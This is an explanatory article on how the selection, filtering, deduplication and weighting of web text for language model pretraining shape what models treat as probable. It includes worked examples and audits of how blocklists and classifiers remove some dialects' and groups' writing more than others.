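# How the choice of training data shapes what language models treat as probable and normal

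## What does a language model learn from its training text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and it can write by picking likely continuations one after another. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of text, called the corpus. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called its parameters, until its predictions fit the corpus. At this stage, the corpus is the model's only source of information about the world and about how people write.

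Most of the training text comes from a crawl, a mass download of web pages. In the corpus of OLMo 2, a family of models with openly published training data, web pages supply over 95% of the text and Wikipedia less than 0.1%, according to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Developers rarely train on a raw crawl. They curate it, which means deciding which pages to keep, in what form, and how often each appears in training. Because the model fits the text that results, curation shifts what the model treats as probable.

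Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, the model learns to predict the text in the corpus. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) describe the usual steps as further training on instructions paired with good responses, then training against a reward that stands in for human preferences. Developers typically add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, so the corpus still influences the assistant to some degree.

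### The training objective

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the string DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the tokens so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" after "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020). The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities the model gives each of its tokens in turn.

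In pretraining, the correct prediction is always the token that comes next in the corpus. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit if the model gave the token a probability of 50%, and about 6.6 bits if it gave 1%. The average penalty over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce it.

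Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus. In 90 cases the next token is A and in 10 it is B. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss on this phrase is

L(q) = −0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂ (1 − q).

If the model gives A a probability of q = 0.5, its average loss is 1 bit. The loss falls to 0.52 bits at q = 0.8 and 0.47 at q = 0.9, but rises to 0.68 at q = 0.99, because each of the ten occurrences of B now adds a large loss. A model that ruled B out would have an infinite loss. The derivative of the loss is zero when 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = 0.9, the frequency of A in the corpus.

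The result holds for any number of continuations. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability no model can remove, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives this equation. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So for every context that occurs in the corpus, the unique best prediction is the corpus's own conditional distribution, which Saunshi and colleagues state as a formal proposition.

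This calculation does not depend on whether the text is true. If the ninety A's are a popular error and the ten B's are correct, the minimum is still at 0.9. It also does not depend on who wrote the text, so ninety copies of one page count as much as ninety pages by independent writers.

Minimising this loss also tends to make a model calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models should come close to this without being trained for it. If answers given with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning and compared confidence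 with accuracy on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated either. Only part of the explanation has a full proof, and calibration is always relative to a set of questions. A base model can be well calibrated on trivia but poorly calibrated on a subject where the corpus is lopsided, because how often people write something can differ from how often it is true.

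### How a model departs from a table of counts

One could try to minimize the loss with a table that records how often each token follows each context, as a fraction of the times that context occurs. This works for short, common phrases, but most longer contexts occur once or never, so the table gives no useful estimate for them. Shortening the context causes other errors. Kalai and colleagues use the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A model that uses only the two words before "her" or "his" has the same context, "out of", in both cases and must get at least half of its continuations wrong.

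Neural networks treat similar contexts alike. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a network with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories and compared its predictions with those of rules based on counts from the training text. Each rule could keep a word of the recent context, drop it, or allow any word in its place. The more often a context had occurred in training, the closer the model's predictions came to the raw counts of the words that followed it. For rare contexts, the model tended to fall back on statistics for parts of the context. Its top prediction matched that of the best-fitting rule in 79% of cases on the stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen chose the best rule after seeing each prediction, so these figures describe the model's behaviour but do not explain it. They still suggest that when filters remove the pages where a context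 is common, the model continues that context using statistics from the most similar remaining text, which other people may have written about other subjects.

This generalisation helps only when contexts have structure in common. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with artificial languages in which simple counting methods outperformed transformers, the standard network design, when the probabilities were arbitrary for each context. Transformers did better when contexts shared parameters.

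Generalisation can also move a model away from strict frequency matching. Krestnikov (2026) tested this directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using corpora of 5,000 mathematical problems in which each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the total probability it assigns to the correct solution and all possible errors. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 48.8%, and 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length. With random errors, the share rose to 59.0%. The model therefore gave random errors less probability than their frequency would predict, but mostly matched the frequency of consistent ones. These results are only suggestive about web text, because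 they come from a single-author preprint on toy corpora. Smaller models also showed no preference for the correct solution, and one false rule of a different construction did receive somewhat less probability than its frequency would predict.

The second departure comes from limited capacity. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) gives an upper bound on the number of contexts for which a model can match arbitrary next-token distributions exactly. The bound is the number of parameters divided by one less than the vocabulary size. With a billion parameters and 50,000 tokens, that is about 20,000 contexts, far fewer than a training corpus contains. The model therefore can't fit everything, and the losses are not spread evenly. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made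 up 30% of the mix or less, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, a smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Gu and colleagues explain this by arguing that training allocates a model's limited capacity where it lowers the loss most, which may leave none for a small part of the mix. The threshold falls as models grow, so the exact percentages do not carry over to today's much larger systems, but halving a group's share of the corpus can reduce what the model learns from it by far more than half.

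A model's learned prior is what it expects before the prompt supplies specific evidence, and a default is what it fills in when the prompt leaves a detail open. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models variants of "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and found that every one leaned towards heads. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias for the coin. Showing past flips in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three flips brought the models' predictions much closer to the intended bias, though even a hundred did not remove the error entirely.

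A prompt overrides training more easily when the two conflict on a plain fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments in which models followed a fluent passage 96% of the time when it contradicted their training. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that overall word frequency has less influence on each prediction as the context becomes more informative. Larger models also tend to depend less on word frequency. The training corpus also affects how much a model relies on the prompt. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen and Lechtenbörger pretrained models on text with the names of people, places and organisations anonymised, and these models relied less on stored facts and more on the evidence they were given. Curation should therefore matter most when a prompt contains little information, as is the case for many ordinary requests.

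### How selection changes the shares

Developers commonly filter a crawl by language, quality and content and then remove duplicates. The effect of all such steps on what the model sees fits into one formula. Let p(x) be the share of document x in the available text. Let w(x) be its selection weight, the average number of times the document appears in training: zero if a filter dropped it, one if the model sees it once, more if developers repeat it. Then

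share of x in training = p(x) w(x) / Σ p(y) w(y),

where the sum runs over all documents y. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the filtered corpus this way for the case where w is simply one or zero. They add that a model of unlimited capacity would reproduce the filtered distribution, which is the frequency-matching result again with the filtered text in place of the original.

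In a hypothetical example, group A writes 80% of the available text and group B writes 20%. Filters keep 30% of A's pages and 10% of B's, and the model sees each remaining page once.

| | Share of available text | Average weight | Product | Share in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 0.3 | 0.24 | 92.3% |
| Group B | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7.7% |

Suppose group A wrote 80% of the pages and group B wrote 20%, and the filters keep 30% of A's pages and 10% of B's. B's share falls to 7.7% (0.02/0.26), and the ratio of A's pages to B's changes from 4:1 to 12:1. For given starting shares, only the ratio between the two retention rates affects B's final share. If the filters kept 10% of both groups' pages, they would discard more text, but B's share would stay at 20%. A filter can reduce B's share without anyone intending it if it scores something on which the two groups' pages differ,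 such as spelling, layout or likeness to an encyclopedia.

Suppose that in the counting example both groups use a certain phrase equally often, A's writers always continue it one way and B's always another, and the pages that survive filtering are typical in this respect. Without filtering, the loss is lowest when the model gives B's continuation a probability of 20%. After filtering, the loss is lowest at 7.7%, so a perfectly trained model will give it that probability. A model with limited capacity may learn even less of B's writing.

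If the model sees each of B's surviving pages three times, B's product rises to 0.06 and its share returns to 20%. But that 20% now comes from only a tenth of B's pages, and whatever set the other nine tenths apart is still missing. Real pipelines also repeat filtered text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) includes one set of experiments that kept the top 10% of Arabic web text and copied it ten times to make up for the lost volume. The average weight of an Arabic page was then one, the same as without filtering, but nine pages in ten had a weight of zero and the remaining one had a weight of ten.

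### Why the effect is hard to see

A training corpus does not show which documents were removed from it. If 7.7% of its text comes from group B, the corpus looks the same whether filters cut B's share from 20% or B wrote only 7.7% of the original text. The usual test of a model, its loss on pages held back from training, does not reveal the difference either if those pages went through the same filters, because a model that fits the filtered text closely will pass.

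Questioning the model does not help much either, because it can write fluently about group B from the pages that filtering kept and has no record of those it removed. Measuring the change requires the crawl as it stood before filtering and the weights that each step applied, which developers have often not released. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, noted that many prominent developers either did not disclose how they had built their corpora or listed their techniques without explaining the reasons for them or their effects.

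## How does a web crawl become a training corpus?

Developers turn a crawl into a corpus in a series of steps, each of which changes the selection weight of some pages, usually to zero. These steps are unusually well documented for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's successor to OLMo 2. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers began with 252.6 billion web documents and pretrained on 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty. Much of what they dropped was spam, junk or duplicates of pages they kept. But each step also depends on somebody's judgement of which text is worth having, which is easy to miss when it is written as a threshold in a script.

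### From web pages to clean text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) combines 96 of these snapshots into FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The choice of sites, and of how many pages to take from each, limits what a corpus can contain, because no later filter can restore a page that the crawler never fetched. Site owners can also restrict crawling. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, an older web corpus, and that the restrictions fall most heavily on well-maintained sources. Developers who want more of a particular kind of text can crawl for it themselves. Ettinger and colleagues crawled academic sites and paper repositories, collected 238 million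 PDFs and kept 108 million.

A web page arrives as HTML, with menus, cookie notices and footers around the text. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text versions, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in them. They extracted the text again from the raw pages, and a model trained on the result scored higher. The choice of extraction software also affects how much text is kept. On 13 snapshots, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, got 994 billion tokens from one extractor and 1,380 billion from another, after the same cleaning and deduplication. They compared the two outputs by eye and judged them about equal in quality.

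The next step is to identify each page's language. FineWeb uses a small classifier to estimate how likely a page is to be in English and removes pages that score below 0.65. Su and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. The threshold determines how much mixed or unusual English stays in the corpus. Language identification tools make more mistakes in other languages. *Fixing the Foundation* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a crawl corpus in 419 languages for which repeated manual audits found failures that the automatic filters had missed.

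Rule-based cleaning then removes text with suspicious surface features. C4's rules delete lines that do not end in a punctuation mark and drop pages that contain a curly bracket or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". Penedo and colleagues measured how much several of these rules removed from one snapshot. The punctuation rule removed around 30% of all tokens, the curly-bracket rule 2.8% and a rule on word lengths 4.3%. The punctuation rule also improved scores on the benchmark they were watching more than any other single rule, but they left it out because it removed too much text.

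In its place they looked for cheaper rules. They computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same snapshot, picked 16 cut-offs where the two differed, and trained a model on the output of each. Three rules survived:

- Drop a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.14% of tokens).
- Drop it if at least 10% of its characters sit in duplicated lines (12.47%).
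- Drop it if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.73%).

Together, these filtering rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The rules treat a poem or a recipe the same as a navigation menu if each is a list of short lines. Similar rules and a restriction to English cut Olmo 3's web pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

Su and colleagues found that the usual filtering rules removed 18.1% of the tokens in their data that a quality classifier rated highly, so they applied the rules only to pages with lower scores.

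### Blocklists and toxicity classifiers

C4 also discards any page that contains a word from a list of "bad words". This takes little compute but is crude, since medical advice and abuse can contain the same word. FineWeb and Olmo 3 instead block the addresses of known adult sites. Dolma, the corpus behind earlier Olmo models, adds a toxicity classifier, which can take the surrounding words into account. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so what it treats as toxic depends on the judgment of whoever labelled them.

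Such filters can make models less accurate. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, labelled the pages of more than 90 snapshots by subject, quality and toxicity. Pages on sensitive subjects had the third-highest share of high-quality text of any subject, because most were news articles on matters such as war and protest. But well-written news about violence can also score high on toxicity, and Parmar and colleagues give this as the reason earlier toxicity filters made models less accurate.

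### How a quality classifier works

After rules filter out broken pages, developers use a quality classifier to choose among the readable ones. They train it on positive examples, which represent the text they want, and negative examples, which are often a random sample of the crawl. For Olmo 3, the positive examples came from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with responses; ELI5, a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms; and two collections of chatbot conversations. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text that had already passed rule-based cleaning and had not been selected for being bad.

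The Olmo 3 classifier uses fastText, a library for fast text classification. It reduces a page to the frequencies of its words, gives each a learned weight and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 on the positives and towards 0 on the negatives. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier would give page x the score

s(x) = p₊(x) / (p₊(x) + p₋(x)),

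where p₊(x) is the probability of the page among the positives and p₋(x) its probability among the negatives. A page nine times as probable among the positives as among the negatives scores 0.9. Accuracy does not enter into the formula. A false claim in the style of a clear explanation can score high, while a careful account in a style that is rare among the positives scores low.

Developers use a threshold to decide which pages to keep. They can set a minimum score or keep a fixed share of pages, such as the top tenth.

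Over the years, the positives have shifted from text that people recommend or publish towards text that resembles an assistant's answer. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the positives were WebText, Wikipedia and books. WebText consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit users' votes helped define quality for the rest of the web. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents DCLM, a project that compared many ways to filter 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and found that filtering by a model was the key step. The DCLM classifier uses instruction data and high-scoring ELI5 posts as its positives, and the Olmo 3 classifier extends that recipe.

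FineWeb-Edu uses grades instead of two piles of examples. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 FineWeb pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of the grades and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. They kept pages whose scores rounded to 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. On the other 50,000 graded pages, the small model reached an F1 score of 82%, which combines the share of its picks that Llama 3 also picked with the share of Llama 3's picks that it found. This score does not show whether teachers would agree with the picks. The resulting corpus has more on education, history and culture than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment and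 travel. Developers still use it. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among the training data of a recent model and reports that this filtering step removed about 92% of the data.

Different classifiers pick different pages. Su and colleagues measured that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers each find only about 10% of the high-quality tokens in the crawl. For Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's corpus, they therefore combined the DCLM classifier with two of the FineWeb-Edu type, trained on grades from two other language models. Each classifier sorted the pages into 20 ranks, and each page kept its best rank. To compare the quality of text across ranks, Su and colleagues continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on text from each rank, then grouped the ranks into five quality levels by the average result on nine benchmarks.

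| Corpus | What served as good text | Size before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Pages linked from Reddit, Wikipedia, books | 45 terabytes of compressed crawl; trained on 300 billion tokens from all sources |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Pages like those Llama 3 graded 3 or higher for school-level educational value | 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion |
| DCLM (2024) | Instruction data and popular ELI5 posts | 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion |
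| Nemotron-CC (2024) | Pages that rank high with any of three classifiers | 99 snapshots to 4.4 trillion original tokens, plus 1.9 trillion rewritten |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | DCLM's positives plus chatbot conversations | 8.14 trillion web tokens after deduplication to 4.51 trillion in training |

Results can depend on which texts serve as examples of good text. Parmar and colleagues selected web pages by their similarity to a target set and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each selection. With Wikipedia and books as the target, average accuracy was 54.71%, compared with 54.30% with no selection. Adding scientific papers to the target lowered it to 54.02%, and scientific papers alone gave 53.71%. Two of the three targets therefore did worse than no selection, though the differences are small enough that they may be partly due to chance. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026)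 defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page is for pretraining, which it calls "only a proxy for downstream benchmark performance".

### Deduplication

Every copy of a page adds to its weight in training, so developers remove copies. FineWeb and Olmo 3 do this before any quality classifier runs. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing a short fingerprint of each document. Removing them shrank the Olmo 3 pool by 67%, from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

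Near copies, such as one article under two different site headers, need a method like MinHash. Penedo and colleagues broke each page into all its sequences of five words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A MinHash function maps each page to a number in such a way that two pages get the same number with probability s. The FineWeb pipeline computes 112 of these numbers per page in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of that is

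1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The chance that two pages are flagged as near-copies is about 5% if their similarity is 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9. The developer sets how alike two pages must be to be flagged by choosing the number and size of the groups of hashes compared. For Olmo 3, removing near-copies cut another 23% of documents. A last pass deleted long passages that recurred across the remaining pages, which made up about 14% of the text.

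More deduplication does not always produce a better corpus. When Penedo and colleagues removed near copies across all 96 snapshots at once, 36 trillion tokens shrank to 4 trillion, and models trained on the result hardly improved. The procedure had kept about 10% of one snapshot from 2013, and a model trained on the kept text did worse than one trained on the removed text. It had removed pages that also appeared in other snapshots, leaving text with a higher proportion of advertisements and keyword lists. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. However, the resulting corpus, FineWeb, can contain dozens of copies of a page that stayed online for years. Su and colleagues estimate that only 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are unique, and 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion.

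Someone also has to decide which copy of a duplicated document to keep. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent, although Parmar and colleagues had found that favouring older documents gave higher average accuracy (60.47%) than favouring newer ones (58.93%).

### Mixture weights and repetition

Developers next decide how much of each source and topic to include. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different random mix, and measured their bits per byte on a suite of benchmarks. A lower score is better and means the model assigns the text a higher probability. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts the score of any mix on each task, then searched for the mix with the best average. They allowed no source to repeat more than about four to seven times.

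For web text, the search gave far more room to science, mathematics and software. In a check with models of 1 billion parameters, the new mix improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte and made 13 of 54 tasks worse. Dividing the tokens in the final mix by those available gives the average selection weight of each source at this step:

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in training | Average weight |
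|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A token from the mathematical pages counted about eight times as much as one from the general web. Web pages also varied widely around their average of 0.55. Ettinger and colleagues divided the pages on each of 24 topics into 20 quality tiers and repeated the better tiers more often. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts the same scheme. This requires a more accurate classifier than a single cut-off does, because errors anywhere in the ranking change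 how often a page is used in training.

### Rewriting by another model

Some developers rewrite web pages before training on them. Su and colleagues used a model with 12 billion parameters to rewrite pages at both ends of their quality scale. It rephrased low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and noise, turning 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. From 451 billion tokens of high-scoring text, it produced about 1.5 trillion in five forms: Wikipedia-style prose, question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages, extracted knowledge and lists of facts. The content of the high-scoring pages therefore gains weight in the corpus, but a later check for duplicates would not find the repetition because the wording differs. What is kept as information and what is removed as noise also depends on the rewriting model, which may remove whatever made the original wording distinctive.

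The gains from rewriting text depend on the form it is rewritten into. Ettinger and colleagues tested Su and colleagues' rewritten text for a later, shorter stage of Olmo 3's training. The question-and-answer pairs helped, but four other forms did worse than natural text. Ettinger and colleagues also had a model turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. A model trained on a mix in which these questions made up half the text scored about 3 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, than one trained on web text alone. Some of that gain may come from practice with the multiple-choice format.

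### Why developers filter, and how benchmarks become a choice of text

Developers filter web text because doing so improves models' scores on the benchmarks they use. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, changing only the web portion. The models scored 42.9% on MMLU with FineWeb-Edu, 53.4% with DCLM and 59.0% with the best part of Nemotron-CC. Filtering also saves computation. In Penedo and colleagues' tests, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next-best open corpus needed 300 billion to reach a similar score.

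Filtering a web crawl reduces the amount of text available for training. Large models now train on 15 trillion tokens or more, and repeated text becomes less useful after about four passes. Su and colleagues therefore built their full corpus to contain about four times as much unique text as DCLM while matching its MMLU score.

Since quality has no independent measure, developers usually set thresholds by training small models on different versions of the corpus and comparing their benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues chose a minimum grade of 3 for FineWeb-Edu as the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests. A minimum of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Su and colleagues compared the two versions on ten benchmarks, and both averaged 53.2%. The stricter version did better on the harder set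 of ARC, a test of school science (48.0% against 44.7%), and worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short everyday scene (70.7% against 75.4%). A developer who cares about science questions would therefore delete 4 trillion tokens that one who cares about everyday scenes would keep. Olmo 3's mixing experiments also produced different mixes depending on whether the test suite was weighted towards mathematics, code or general questions.

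Researchers also select the benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues kept those that gave stable, rising, better-than-chance scores with small models, and Ettinger and colleagues dropped tests that were too noisy. These requirements are sensible for an experiment, but they mean that developers setting the threshold have no evidence in favor of text whose value shows up only in larger models or in uses that no multiple-choice test covers.

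Nor do small models reliably show which text is best for large ones. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of Common Crawl text, 14 by filtering and nine with rewritten text. They trained more than 2,000 models on them, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. For each version they fitted the standard formula

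loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that remains however large both become. Filtering changed every constant in the formula, and often in opposing directions. The fitted curves crossed frequently, so a version that gave the lowest loss at small scale could lose to another at larger scale. With as much computation as Llama 3.1's largest model used, the best number of parameters differed by up to 14 times between versions, and the best number of tokens per parameter by up to 182 times.

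Deduplication stood out among the filters. Ardalani and colleagues estimate that removing exact copies, which left 83% of the text, cut the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. They estimate that the most aggressive removal of near copies cut it by a factor of 300 compared with no deduplication and 10 compared with exact deduplication. These three ratios cannot all be right, since 10 times 100 is 1,000, not 300, and they rest on curves extended well beyond the largest models trained, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The study also measures loss on held-out text, not benchmark scores, and the filters' rankings by fitted constants agreed only moderately from one set of test texts to another.

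### A corpus selected by licence

Text can also be selected for its legal status rather than its predicted usefulness. Common Corpus, assembled by Langlais and colleagues, contains about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. It includes government and legal documents, digitised books and newspapers, scientific papers, code, Wikipedia, transcripts of 2 million openly licensed YouTube videos, and facts from the Wikidata database written out as text. Nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each. The corpus overlaps very little with FineWeb. In a check of FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains, less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names matched.

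Developers who select text by licence still have to make the other judgements. Many of the books and newspapers are more than 80 years old, and Langlais and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier to remove passages that fall short of modern standards. They also used a language model to repair scanning errors, and on badly damaged pages it effectively rewrites the text. The licence rule favours public institutions, open-access science and authors whose copyright has lapsed, and it leaves out most of what people write online today.

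Two small models trained on the corpus did about as well as others of their size on a multilingual grammar test. On a test of story endings, the larger one scored 52.6%, while Google's comparable Gemma 3 model scored 59.4%. Gemma's developers had far more text to draw on, so the gap cannot be attributed to the licence rule alone. Langlais and colleagues consider 2 trillion tokens enough only for small models.

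## Whose writing do the filters remove?

A filter meant to remove obscenity or poor prose can also change whose writing a corpus contains, because the features it measures are more common in some groups' writing than in others'. Researchers audit a filter by comparing how much of each group's text it removes. Web pages rarely identify their authors, so the audits group texts by substitutes such as dialect, place of origin or the people mentioned. These audits do not all measure the same thing, since a text that mentions women may not have been written by a woman.

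### Word lists, identity terms and dialect

The word list that C4 uses to discard pages was originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false alarm only removes a suggestion. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents were about three times as long as the rest on average, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

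Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The removals in the other 69% were not necessarily mistakes, since the list also targets slurs and abuse, and a cluster's topic does not determine whether each page in it is acceptable.

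They also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention. Words for sexual orientations were most strongly associated with removal, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", they classed 22% and 36% respectively as not offensive or not sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect using a model trained on 60 million tweets to link word use to census data for the place each tweet came from. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American Language and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans use, made up 0.07% of C4's documents after filtering. One reason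 the removal rates differ is that the same word can be an insult in one community and an ordinary or friendly form of address in another, and a blocklist removes documents containing either use.

The 42% figure may be unreliable, because the dialect model behind it often picks out texts that have no features of the dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to judge 1,054 C4 texts that the same model had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave at least 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, and few people would object to removing those from a corpus.

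The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Deas and colleagues' own counts imply that the blocklist removed 37% of the texts that the model labels as African American Language. They then used a separate tool to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as "He be driving" for a habitual action, and all of them were rarer after filtering. Some declined more than others. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent construction before filtering but became far less common.

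Even the text in the dialect that passes the filters may not be by native speakers. The three speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts in which companies imitated the dialect.

### Unequal removal from equal amounts of harmful text

A filter may remove more of one group's text because more of it is harmful, or because the filter makes more mistakes on it. Let h be the share of a group's pages that are harmful, T the share of harmful pages that the filter catches, and F the share of acceptable pages that it removes by mistake. Then

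share removed = hT + (1 − h)F.

Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 pages each, 5% of them harmful. A word list catches 80% of the harmful pages in each group. But the listed words also appear in 2% of A's acceptable pages and 20% of B's, because B's writers use some of them in harmless ways.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages removed | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful pages kept | 100 | 100 |
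| Acceptable pages removed | 190 | 1,900 |
| Acceptable pages kept | 9,310 | 7,600 |
| Share of all pages removed | 5.9% | 23% |

The filter removes about four times as much of B's text as of A's, although both groups wrote the same amount of harmful text. B's share of the corpus falls from 50% to 45%. Even after the extra removals, 1.3% of B's remaining text is harmful, against 1.1% of A's, because 100 harmful pages remain from each group but fewer acceptable pages remain from B.

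The removal rates in C4 do not show whether the list makes more mistakes on African American documents or whether more of those documents are harmful. If 5% of the documents in each dialect were harmful and the list caught 80% of them, it would also have to remove 2.3% of acceptable White-aligned documents and 40% of acceptable African American ones to produce the overall removal rates of 6.2% and 42%. If the list instead removed 2.3% of acceptable documents in both dialects, about half of the African American documents would have to be harmful. Both causes could also contribute, so an auditor has to read a sample of removed pages from each group.

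### Toxicity filters and the people a page mentions

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on text that mentions known people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They then found the names in the documents and looked up each person's gender and origin in a dataset derived mainly from Wikidata. They use "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

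| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
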